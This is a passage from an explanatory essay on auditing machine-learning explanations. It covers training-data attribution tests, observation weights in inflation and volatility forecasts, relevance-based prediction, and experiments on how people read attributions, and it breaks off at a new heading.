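The three-case regression from the first section shows how this works, with the prediction at (2, 1) as the query. The score of a case should be the effect of including it, which is its removal effect with the sign reversed. The true scores are therefore −1, 0 and 1, and the influence function estimates them as −1/3, 0 and 1/3. The last column shows the result of mistakenly using the contributions 1, 0 and 4 as influence scores.

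| Cases kept | Prediction after retraining | Sum of true scores | Sum of influence estimates | Sum of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 4 | −1 | −0.33 | 1 |
| First and third | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Second and third | 6 | 1 | 0.33 | 4 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The contributions put the last two subsets in the wrong order. Each is one rank off, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × (0 + 1 + 1) / (3 × 8) = 0.5.

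The influence estimates get a perfect score even though they are a third of their true size. If a report includes how much an output would change, the auditor also has to compare the sizes.

The score also assumes that the effects of different cases add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) evaluated predictors that take a whole subset into account. One of them had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the results of retraining, but the sum of its scores for individual cases had a correlation of only 0.386. A low score can therefore mean that cases interact in ways that individual scores cannot express.

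Random variation between training runs lowers the score too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, derive the size of this effect for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which was close to the rank correlation in their tests:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of training runs per subset, and λ is the variance due to random seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For a small image classifier, λ was 3.43, so perfect attributions would score 0.77 with five runs per subset and 0.48 with one. For GPT-2 small, λ was 0.39, so perfect attributions would score 0.96 with five runs. EK-FAC, one of the curvature methods from the section on language models, scored 0.464 on GPT-2 small, so seed noise explains little of the shortfall.

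Auditors can estimate λ from two runs per subset and correct for it. Vary and colleagues found that this reproduced the usual five-run score as accurately with two to five times fewer training runs. A separate correction for small numbers of subsets made 32 subsets as informative as 96. The test still takes a lot of compute, since 32 subsets with two runs each require 64 training runs.

In these experiments, each subset left out a random half of the data. A high score is therefore not direct evidence about the effect of deleting a few selected examples. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, such deletions had weak and inconsistent effects.

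### Plant a known cause

The tests so far compare the recovered weights with the model's behaviour, but the auditor rarely knows what the correct weights are. To address this, researchers train a model on data with a planted shortcut, such as a mark that appears mostly on one class of images, and check whether the shortcut shows up in the recovered weights.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models on three versions of a set of cat and dog pictures. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, so it helped to tell them apart. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks. Models trained on the first version used the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.92 on similar images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark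 no longer indicated the animal.

They then tested five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of relevance propagation. All five gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, regardless of the model's training data. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been useful in training explained only 2% to 3%. The area's importance was highest for models trained on images without watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model, produced similar maps.

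An auditor who saw the watermark highlighted in an attribution map and concluded that the model relied on it would therefore have been right about the first model and wrong about the other two. Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the contributions, so signed maps might distinguish the models better. The drop in accuracy revealed the shortcut without any attribution method.

Other recent tests had mixed results:

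- *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) planted shortcuts in classifiers that use both images and text. Its method flagged all of the image shortcuts and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms on inputs without a shortcut. But those inputs can't show whether the method would also flag a mark that the model ignores, which was the problem in the watermark experiment.
- *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used 100 pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, had to pick out the internal features affected by the edit. It scored 0.79 when the edit inserted words but only 0.52, close to chance, when it removed them.

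A good planted-cause test needs a control model for which the planted feature is useless. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trains 11 classifiers, increasing the share of training images that contain a coloured block from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Weights that describe the model should shift gradually as it comes to rely on the block. The corpus-filtering experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues provides a similar test for weights on training cases, because the researchers knew which sentences taught the model a pattern.

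Planted causes are usually simpler and more obvious than real ones, so a method that fails to find them is unlikely to be reliable for subtle causes. Even a method that finds the planted causes may miss subtler ones.

### Repeat with new seeds

Explanations can differ because the method uses random samples or because training produced a different model. To separate these causes, the auditor should first rerun the method on the same model with new seeds. Any differences between these runs are estimation error.

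In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times for each prediction, each time with a new sample of 100 reference cases. For a transformer that predicts credit problems, the most important variable differed between runs in 42.9% of pairwise comparisons. On two smaller data sets, the same variable ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

How stable the explanations appear depends on the measure. The credit explanations looked stable when measured by the numerical distance between lists of contributions, even though small changes were enough to reorder variables with similar contributions. Replacing the random reference cases with a fixed summary of the data made the runs agree much more, but the top three variables then often differed from those obtained by running SHAP with the full data. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the results of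 several runs instead of presenting one as the explanation.

The next step is to retrain the model. If the explanations change after retraining, each may still be correct for its own model. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 100 networks, varying the starting parameters, the order of the data, the dropout pattern or all three. They then selected networks with similar accuracy and, whenever two networks predicted the same class, compared their most important inputs.

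On tabular data, agreement on which inputs were important was generally lowest among networks with different starting parameters, and higher when only the data order or dropout changed. These differences in agreement were smaller on images. Apicella and colleagues advise developers to record a separate seed for each source of randomness. If an auditor averages explanations over several models, the report should also state how often each input was among the most important.

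How much the weights vary between training runs depends on the application. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), a study of gene activity, found that the typical spread of a gene's rank across seeds was about 0.10 for ordinary integrated gradients, compared with the 0.278 expected from unrelated rankings. But *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) found that some molecules ranked near the top in one training run were near the bottom in another.

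Caraker and colleagues offer a test for whether one input matters more than another across training runs. The auditor trains at least five models and divides the average difference between the two inputs' importance by its standard error. The order is unstable if the result is between −1.96 and 1.96. For example, if the differences across 25 models average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the result is 0.1 / (0.2 / √25) = 2.5, so the order passes. The test applies only to the average, and if the differences in this example follow a normal distribution, about 31% of individual models would still have the opposite order.

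Rankings of training data also vary across seeds and checkpoints. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) measured their stability for models of tabular data trained on synthetic tasks. Stability was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK, another gradient-based method. Grouping the tasks by the process that generated them raised these figures to 0.91, 0.84 and 0.84. The paper notes that reproducible methods can still disagree with each other.

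### Compare with a second method

The second method should measure the same thing in a different way, because two methods that share an assumption, such as fixed attention weights, can agree by making the same error. For example, an auditor can check gradients by changing inputs slightly, or influence estimates by retraining. If the methods disagree, the auditor should first check that both explain the same output and use the same baseline, and then test the disputed input or training case directly.

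Developers can make explanations look benign, so auditors need to compute the weights themselves, using direct access to the deployed model and the full reference data.

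## Making the weights readable to a person

Weights can pass every test in the previous section and still mean nothing to a reader. An economist can go by date through the 235 quarterly weights in the inflation models of Goulet Coulombe and colleagues. But a language model's training data can consist of millions of documents in no particular order, and the reader has to open a document with a high weight and guess why it mattered.

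### Summarizing a list of weights

Even 235 weights are a lot to take in, so Goulet Coulombe and colleagues summarize them with measures borrowed from investment portfolios. Suppose a model forecasts inflation from eight past quarters, in which inflation averaged 3%:

| Quarter | Inflation | Weight | Weight × distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 9% | −0.2 | −1.2 |
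| 4 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 1% | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 7 | −2% | 0.4 | −2.0 |
| 8 | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1.0 | −3.5 |

The forecast is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5%.

- Concentration is the share of the total absolute weight that belongs to the largest weights. The absolute weights here add up to 1.4 and the two largest to 0.9, so two of the eight quarters have 64% of the weight. Equal weights would give them 25%.
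- The short position is the sum of the negative weights, −0.2.
- Leverage is the sum of all the weights, which is 1 here. A sum above 1 amplifies past outcomes and a sum below 1 dampens them. (This is unrelated to the leverage of a training case in a regression.)
- Turnover adds up the absolute changes in the weights from one forecast to the next. If the next forecast moved 0.3 of weight from quarter 7 to quarter 3, the turnover would be 0.6.

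The negative weight on quarter 3 means the model treats the present as the opposite of that quarter. Inflation in quarter 3 was 6 points above average, so the model lowers its forecast by 1.2 points. This assumes that opposite conditions have equal and opposite effects. If they do, the model can use each past case to forecast under opposite conditions as well as similar ones. But a boom may not raise inflation by as much as a slump lowers it, so a large negative weight is a reason to examine the forecast more closely.

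Quarter 1 has the largest weight but leaves the forecast unchanged, because inflation was average that quarter. The same happened in the actual forecasts of GDP growth for the end of 2009. The models gave high weights to the first quarters of earlier recoveries, but growth in those quarters had been close to average, so a chart of the contributions is almost flat. A reader who saw only that chart might think the models had found no similar periods.

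An analyst who distrusts the comparison with quarter 7 may want to leave it out. Setting its entry in the last column to zero raises the forecast by 2 points, to 1.5%. Multiplying the weights by the inflation rates themselves and dropping quarter 7's term, 0.4 × −2, raises the forecast by only 0.8 points, to 0.3%. The results differ because the remaining weights sum to 0.6, which pulls the second forecast towards zero instead of towards the average. The report should therefore state which calculation it uses. Neither calculation gives the effect of removing quarter 7 from the training data, which would require retraining the model.

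### Inflation forecasts during the pandemic

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues trained seven types of model on data up to the end of 2019 and used them to forecast US inflation one quarter ahead. For the third quarter of 2020, just after the first Covid shutdowns, every forecast was too low. Inflation was 4.5%, but some forecasts were as low as −5%.

The weights help explain the error. The machine learning models put too much weight on the 2008–09 financial crisis, particularly the last quarter of 2008, when oil prices had also fallen sharply. The standard neural network gave a weight of over 20% to the first quarter of 2009 and almost 10% to the last quarter of 2001, compared with 0.4% for each quarter under equal weighting. Ridge regression and the hemisphere network, a neural network whose structure follows economic theory, also gave large negative weights to the inflation surge of the late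 1970s.

The table summarizes the weights for this forecast. Concentration is the share of the weight on the 5% of quarters with the largest weights, and turnover covers all forecasts from early 2020 to early 2024.

| Model | Concentration | Leverage | Short position | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 51% | 1.00 | 0 | 10 |
| Boosted trees | 49% | 1.00 | 0 | 13 |
| Neural network | 35% | 3.18 | −0.13 | 16 |
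| Hemisphere network | 18% | 0.43 | −2.41 | 27 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 22% | 0.99 | −2.42 | 90 |
| Ridge regression | 16% | 1.00 | −5.27 | 98 |
| Factor model | 16% | 1.00 | −18.78 | 265 |

Low concentration is not always reassuring, because a forecast can still be what remains after large positive and negative amounts cancel out. The factor model, a linear regression on past values and a few common trends in the data, has one of the lowest concentrations, but its negative weights sum to −18.78. All its weights sum to 1, so the positive ones sum to 19.78.

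Goulet Coulombe and colleagues argue that an analyst with the weights could have removed the implausible comparisons, which would have been enough to eliminate the forecast of falling prices from ridge regression and the hemisphere network. However, they chose these comparisons after the outcome was known. For the previous quarter, boosted trees had produced a very accurate low forecast by also giving weight to the 2008 financial crisis, along with early 2015. An analyst with a rule against comparisons with 2008 would have spoiled that forecast. The analyst has to decide which comparisons to remove using knowledge of the present that the weights don't contain.

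In early 2021, the models differed in how much weight they gave the 1970s. Ridge regression gave most weight to the 2010s and forecast inflation of about 2%, but the outcome was 4%. Kernel ridge regression gave more weight to 1974–86 and forecast too high a rate. The hemisphere network gave weight to both the second inflation surge of the 1970s and recent years of low inflation. The paper is inconsistent about the standard neural network and boosted trees, placing their forecasts just above 2% in one passage and near the long-run average of 3.6% in another.

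For the second quarter, the hemisphere network gave weight to both surges and accurately forecast 5%. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues conclude that by mid-2021 an analyst would have had quantitative support for expecting high inflation to return. But the standard network almost ignored the 1970s, predicted a sharp fall in inflation and missed by 7.5 percentage points. An analyst could see from the weights what the two networks disagreed about, but still needed another reason to believe one of them. A jump in the standard network's weights from the previous quarter, when its forecast had been reasonable, would have been a warning sign.

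By the second quarter of 2022, when inflation peaked, all the models discussed in detail except ridge regression gave high weights to the 1970s. They still differed on the exact quarters:

| Model | First peak in the weights | Second peak in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees and neural network | 1973, third quarter | 1978, fourth quarter |
| Hemisphere network | 1974, second quarter | 1980, first quarter |
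| Kernel ridge regression | 1975, second quarter | 1980, third quarter |

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues link the peak in late 1978 to the Iranian Revolution. The dates vary by up to seven quarters between models, so an auditor can report that the forecasts drew on the oil crises of the 1970s but should be wary of tying a weight to a single event.

Similarity also means different things in different models. Ridge weights don't depend on the outcomes, so a ridge regression that forecast GDP growth would have the same weights as one that forecast inflation, given the same inputs and penalty. The list of similar periods from a ridge regression therefore isn't specific to inflation, whereas a neural network's weights change with the target.

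### Recession forecasts

Only the standard neural network and the factor model forecast a clear contraction in US GDP for the last quarter of 2008. The network gave weight to every major recession in its training data, particularly the one in 1974.

In 2022, after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates rapidly, the network and the random forest forecast a contraction for early 2023 that didn't happen. Both gave heavy weight to the financial crisis and to earlier periods of rapid rate rises. Professional forecasters also expected a slowdown. Kernel ridge regression, which drew on the recessions of the early 1980s, put the probability of a recession in August 2023 at 89%.

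An economist could have given a convincing explanation of the weights in both cases. A list of plausible precedents is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right, although an implausible list is a good reason to investigate.

### What smoothing and grouping hide

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues plot four-quarter moving averages of the weights, which are easier to read than hundreds of separate values. But averages can hide negative weights. In the eight-quarter example, the first four quarters have a total weight of 0.4 and average inflation of 5%, 2 points above the overall average. A reader with only these figures would expect those quarters to raise the forecast by about 0.8 points. They actually lowered it by 1.2 points, because the quarter with 9% inflation has the negative weight.

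*LGB+* reports weights for both single quarters and four-quarter windows. It forecast that unemployment would rise by 0.98 percentage points in spring 2009, near the end of the Great Recession, and the actual rise was 1.03. In that forecast, the windows for the year to early 2009 and the 1974–75 recession had the weights of 0.35 and 0.24 mentioned earlier. With equal weights on the roughly 190 quarters available, any four would have had a total weight of about 0.02. The windows make it easy to see that the model combined the recent rise in unemployment with the mid-1970s recession, but they don't show whether the weight was on one quarter or all four.

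Overlapping windows can also make the evidence look broader than it is. In a forecast of the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates for late 2024, the highest-ranked window was the calendar year 1981, with a weight of 0.154. The next window, with a weight of 0.152, started one quarter later, so the two shared three of their four quarters.

A ranking of the highest weights leaves out negative ones too. For housing construction in September 2022, after mortgage rates had roughly doubled, the model gave negative weights to quarters around 1983. Those quarters were a sensible opposite case because interest rates were falling and housing starts rebounded by about 60%. An auditor who groups the weights should therefore also publish the ungrouped list, and sum each group's contributions separately from its weights.

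### Influential examples in large data sets

Grouping is harder without dates, and different summaries of the same scores can lead to opposite conclusions. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) examined which training documents affect how confident language models claim to be. It compared documents related to a question's content with documents about confidence, some of which matched only on superficial cues such as the word "confidence". For one 13-billion-parameter model, documents about confidence ranked first more often, but the ten highest scores for content-related documents had a higher average than the ten highest for documents about confidence.

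Looking at the top examples works best when the problem is visible. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) deliberately mislabelled some training images and then listed the ten that were most harmful for a misclassified image. All ten were mislabelled for handwritten digits, where anyone can see the wrong label, but only three were for chest X-rays. Some of the scans had odd patterns or artefacts, but a reader can't tell from the list whether these caused the error.

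Obvious properties of a text don't fully explain its influence either. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) had a language model rate examples of bad advice for wrongness, overconfidence, potential harm, subtlety and other properties. The ratings for wrongness and overconfidence correlated only moderately with the influence scores. Choosing training examples by these ratings changed the trained model's behaviour less than choosing them by influence.

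In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) try to make the results more readable by estimating how a training example affects a concept inside the model, such as malice. Ordinary influence functions estimate the example's effect on the probability of one exact text, so they often find examples that share that text's wording. The concept is a direction in the model's internal activity, found for example with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. In the formula q′H⁻¹g, the gradient of the activity along this direction replaces q, the gradient of the query's loss.

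To test the method, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four data sets. Half of each set consisted of ordinary examples and half of harmful or wrong ones: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. They then removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained the model and had a language model score its answers for malice. On all four data sets, concept influence gave better control over the malice score than ordinary influence functions did. Training on only the highest-ranked 10–20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on the full set.

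Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with concept influence and 1,161 with ordinary influence functions, not counting the curvature calculation. A shortcut that only measures how strongly each training text activates the concept took 57 seconds, but it sometimes failed on the mathematics data.

The shortcut did well on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations for training assistants. Fine-tuning a model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that the shortcut ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8.

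Kowal and colleagues also grouped training examples by features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One query was an answer that recommended violent revenge and mentioned identity checks and speech laws in passing. The top groups under ordinary influence included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while those under concept influence included historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing whole groups and retraining changed the malice score more when the groups were chosen using concept influence.

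The second list is easier to understand partly because the researchers had already chosen malice as the concept. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular problem has no direction to measure influence on.

### Experiments with human readers

Even simple, exact weights don't always help people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 participants across four experiments estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The regression used either two or eight variables, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't. Its predictions were the same in every version.

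In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-variable model's coefficients were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they weren't more likely to follow it when it was right. The model badly overpriced two unusual apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and people who saw coefficients were worse at correcting these errors. In a later analysis, people who saw all eight coefficients were worst at guessing the model's predictions.

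The likely reason is information overload. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the difference in catching errors almost disappeared. People who saw coefficients also corrected errors better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing the model. An auditor can therefore point out what is unusual about a case and ask readers for their own judgment before showing them the weights.

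*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate highlights on an input need to be. Two hundred people saw curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether a short section contained a peak or a valley. Each curve had a heat map that was supposed to mark this section. Participants were split into four groups of about 50, whose heat maps overlapped with the true section by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, they predicted the AI's decision for 20 new curves.

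| Overlap with the true section | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, but the two lower levels were clearly worse than 100%. Even with perfect highlights, many people stayed close to chance while others did very well. Most could not name the pattern. So an auditor can't assume that readers will understand a heat map just because it is correct.

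Finding an unexpected flaw is harder still. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on an irrelevant signal in the images. Participants saw input highlights, concept scores, a ranking of influential training images, or predictions alone. None of the explanations helped people who hadn't been told about possible irrelevant signals. Among those who had, only the concept scores helped, and only when the signal was visible.

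Experiments comparing input highlights with examples conflict on which are safer. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people who saw examples decided more accurately on two tasks than people or the AI did alone. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights were less accurate than people who had no AI. But *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) warns that good examples can persuade people to accept wrong advice. A well-chosen historical precedent could have the same effect on an economist, though neither study tested this.

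Highlights can help when they make an error obvious. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) gave people an AI's suggested route through a maze. In one study with 286 participants, they followed wrong suggestions less often when the explanation highlighted where the route went through a wall. But a reader can't tell from a weight on 1974 whether the comparison is wrong.

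Language models are poor substitutes for human readers in tests of how well a reader can predict a model's behaviour. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), by Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, reports that machine learning researchers who read fine-tuning data correctly predicted a behaviour it would cause in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that highlighting whole sentences was the most useful form of input attribution for predicting a model's answers, but the reader in that test was a language model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can predict correctly without using the explanation, so their success doesn't show that the explanation helped.

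An auditor can test a display of the weights on a sample of its intended readers. One group sees the weights and the other sees only the model's outputs, and both predict the model's output for new cases. Baer and colleagues calculated that with 50 people per group and 20 predictions each, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points between the groups.

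## Forecasting with explicit weights on past cases

Czasonis and colleagues propose relevance-based prediction as an alternative to neural networks. It keeps the past data and calculates new weights on the past cases for every forecast, without a training run, so the weights don't need to be recovered afterwards.

### How relevance sets the weights

The weight of a past case depends on its relevance, which combines its similarity to the present with how unusual it was. Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington (2023), in *Relevance-Based Prediction*, define the parts as follows:

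similarity = −½ (xᵢ − xₜ) Ω⁻¹ (xᵢ − xₜ)′

informativeness = (xᵢ − x̄) Ω⁻¹ (xᵢ − x̄)′

relevance = similarity + ½ (informativeness of the past case + informativeness of the new case)

Here xᵢ is the row of variables for the past case, xₜ is the row for the new case and x̄ is the average of all past cases. Ω is the covariance matrix of the variables. Its inverse puts the variables on a common scale and stops correlated ones from counting twice. With a single variable, each distance is a squared difference divided by the variance.

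Suppose one variable had past values of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and is now 2. The past values have an average of 0 and a variance of 20/3, so the new case has an informativeness of 0.6.

| Past case | Outcome | Similarity | Informativeness | Relevance | Weight, no censoring | Weight, half censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 | −1.875 | 1.35 | −0.9 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.675 | 0.15 | −0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
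| 1 | 2 | −0.075 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 7 | −0.075 | 1.35 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Forecast | | | | | 4.5 | 5.3 |

The last two cases are equally similar to the new one, but the second of them is further from the average and has three times the relevance of the first. Czasonis and colleagues justify this with information theory, in which rare events carry more information. But a typing error can look like a rare event, so an auditor should check the most heavily weighted cases against the original records.

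### Why this is linear regression when nothing is left out

When the method uses all N cases, each weight is 1/N + relevance/(N − 1). Multiplying out the three distances cancels most of the terms and leaves

relevance = (xᵢ − x̄) Ω⁻¹ (xₜ − x̄)′

The sum of weight × outcome is then the average outcome plus (xₜ − x̄) times the least-squares coefficients. This is the forecast of a linear regression with an intercept. In the example, the average outcome is 3.5 and the slope is 0.5, so the regression forecast is 3.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.5, as in the table.

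Goulet Coulombe (2025), in *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism*, rewrites the same weights in transformer terms. The new case supplies the query, the past cases supply the keys, and the past outcomes are the values. A single matrix W, chosen so that WW′ = (X′X)⁻¹, turns the variables into queries and keys. In the three-case regression from the first section, one such W turns a case (a, b) into ((a + b)/√6, (a − b)/√2). The new case (2, 1) becomes (3/√6, 1/√2), and the first past case (1, 0) becomes (1/√6, 1/√2). Their inner product is 3/6 + 1/2 = 1, which is the first case's observation weight. The inner products for the other two past cases are 0 and 1, which also match their observation weights.

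This is a restricted form of attention because it has no softmax, so the weights can be negative. Many other matrices WW′ would fit a single list of outcomes equally well, but Goulet Coulombe proves that only (X′X)⁻¹ gives the best fit for every possible list.

The result doesn't turn a language model's attention weights into observation weights, and Goulet Coulombe doesn't claim that language models perform least squares.

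Putting the softmax back gives Attention Regression, another explicit weighting scheme, which learns its measure of similarity from the data. It predicted less accurately than an ordinary neural network on seven of eight standard data sets. The largest gap was on a data set about aircraft wings, where it explained 76% of the variance and the network explained 92%.

### Censoring, fit and the grid

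Relevance-based prediction departs from linear regression when it censors the less relevant cases. With n cases kept, the weights are

wᵢ = 1/N + c/(n − 1) × (δᵢrᵢ − (n/N) r̄)

where rᵢ is the relevance of case i, δᵢ is 1 for kept cases and 0 for censored ones, and r̄ is the average relevance of the kept cases. The factor c corrects for the extra spread of relevance among the kept cases. It is Σrᵢ²/(N − 1) over all cases, divided by Σrᵢ²/(n − 1) over the kept ones.

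Keeping the two most relevant cases in the example gives r̄ = 0.6 and c = 0.6/0.9 = 2/3, which produce the weights in the last column of the table. These weights still sum to 1, as Czasonis and colleagues prove for any threshold. Each censored case still has a weight of 0.05, so a case that a report describes as "censored" can still have affected the forecast.

The method next has to decide how much to censor and which variables to use. It relies on fit, the squared correlation between the weights and the past outcomes. In the example, fit is 0.238 without censoring and 0.643 with it. The 2023 version tried many combinations and used the one with the highest fit. The version in the volatility paper averages over a grid instead. Each cell of the grid combines a selection of variables with a censoring rule, and its share in the average is proportional to its adjusted fit:

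adjusted fit = K × (fit + asymmetry)

K is the number of variables in the cell. Asymmetry is half the squared difference between two correlations, one between the outcomes and weights built from the kept cases, and one between the outcomes and weights built from the censored cases. These correlations are 0.80 and 0.09 in the example, so asymmetry is 0.254 and adjusted fit is 0.897. If the uncensored cell counts as having no asymmetry, its share is 0.238/(0.238 + 0.897), or 21%, and the other cell's is 79%. The combined weights are 0.03, 0.07, 0.27 and 0.63, and the forecast is 5.13.

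Applied to the past outcomes, the combined weights give the forecast, but an auditor can't use them to calculate the exact effect of changing an outcome, because the shares also depend on the outcomes. Suppose the first outcome had been 0 instead of 4. Its weight of 0.03 implies that the forecast would be 0.12 lower, but rerunning the method lowers it by 0.21, because the change also raises the share of the uncensored cell, which has the lower forecast, from 21% to 45%. The weights within a single cell do give the exact effect.

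### The volatility test

For each month from the end of 1999 to September 2023, Czasonis and colleagues forecast the volatility of daily US stock returns over the following quarter. They used 14 variables, including recent volatility and returns, the volatility implied by option prices, interest rates, inflation and public debt. Both methods received new data every five years. The errors below are in percentage points of daily volatility, which averaged 1.1%.

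| Method | Correlation with outcomes | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Network, 1 layer of 1,000 nodes | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Network, 1 layer of 100 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Network, 10 layers of 10 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Network, 10 layers of 100 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Relevance-based prediction | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Relevance-based prediction, half with the highest fit | 0.66 | 0.50 |

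The results for the best network and relevance-based prediction are too close to tell which is more accurate. The 286 monthly forecasts overlap, so they cover only about 95 separate quarters. Czasonis and colleagues make a fair argument for their method when they point out that a forecaster wouldn't have known in advance which network would do best.

The 0.66 is less convincing. No network was scored on the same half of the forecasts, so the 0.66 and the network's 0.54 cover different sets of months, and the months behind the 0.66 may have been easier for every method. The forecasts also seem to have been split at the median fit over the whole test. Each forecast's own fit was available at the time, but nobody could have known that median in 2000.

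An earlier paper gives some reason to think that fit would also have separated a network's more reliable forecasts from its less reliable ones. In *The Virtue of Transparency*, Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington (2024) computed fit on simulated data for rival models that resemble a network with one hidden layer whose parameters stay random. When one of these models forecast an above-median outcome, the actual outcome was 1.55 above average if fit was high and 0.16 above if fit was low. For relevance-based prediction, the figures were 2.11 and 0.77.

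Czasonis and Turkington work at State Street Associates, part of the financial company State Street, and Kritzman runs the investment firm Windham Capital Management. Czasonis's team supplies research to institutional investors through indicators and advisory projects. The volatility paper appears on State Street's *Prediction* page. These ties don't make the results wrong, but the people who developed the method also chose the four networks they compared it with.

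### The weights for January 2008

For the quarter after January 2008, relevance-based prediction forecast a daily volatility of 1.3%, and the outcome was 1.4%. Czasonis and colleagues list the three months with the highest weights and the three with the lowest:

| Past month | Weight | Volatility in the following quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| October 1990 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
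| November 1987 | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| March 1995 | −0.1% | 0.5% |
| August 1994 | −0.1% | 0.7% |
| February 1995 | −0.2% | 0.5% |

An investor can easily see the logic, since the months with the highest weights followed a crash and the invasion of Kuwait, while those with the lowest weights were calm. For a forecast made in June 2014, when the market was quiet, October 1987 had one of the lowest weights (−0.6%).

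The data for January 2008 contained 225 months, so equal weights would be 0.44% each. The six months in the table contribute only about 0.17 percentage points of the 1.3% forecast, and the other 219 contribute the rest, so an auditor should ask for the full list of months with their contributions. The outcome for October 1987 is the volatility from November to January, which excludes the crash itself.

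### Do networks hide the effect of past cases?

The fourth endnote of the volatility paper undercuts its claim that nobody can observe how past cases affect a network's forecasts. It cites tangent kernel theory, which treats a very wide network as a regression on a large set of transformed variables. Czasonis and colleagues write that, to the extent that this holds for a real network, the network is a nonlinear transformation followed by a regularized linear regression. They had already proved that linear regression is a weighted average of past outcomes, so the same result would give the network's weights on past cases. However, they use the connection between networks and regression only to discuss overfitting.

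Czasonis and colleagues carried out such a recovery in the 2024 paper. They took 16 past cases, generated 1,000 random transformations of one variable and condensed them into 15 components. They then converted the regression's forecasts into weights on the 16 cases. The past case with the same input as the new one had a weight of 30% when the model used five components, 65% with ten and 100% with all 15. The 15-component model had memorized that case, which wasn't obvious from its coefficients. They still call such models opaque, but in their conclusion they recommend this conversion as a way to see how each past case informs the forecast.

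A proof by Czasonis, Kritzman and colleagues shows that linear regression lets a forecaster see the "votes" of the past cases, but their *Confidence Revisited* (2025) repeats the claim that neither linear regression nor machine learning does.

Czasonis and colleagues are right about someone who has only the network. But relevance-based prediction needs the past data for every forecast, so the fair comparison is with someone who has both the network and its past data. The last-layer method can then supply weights on past cases for the network as well.

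### A comparison by MIT students

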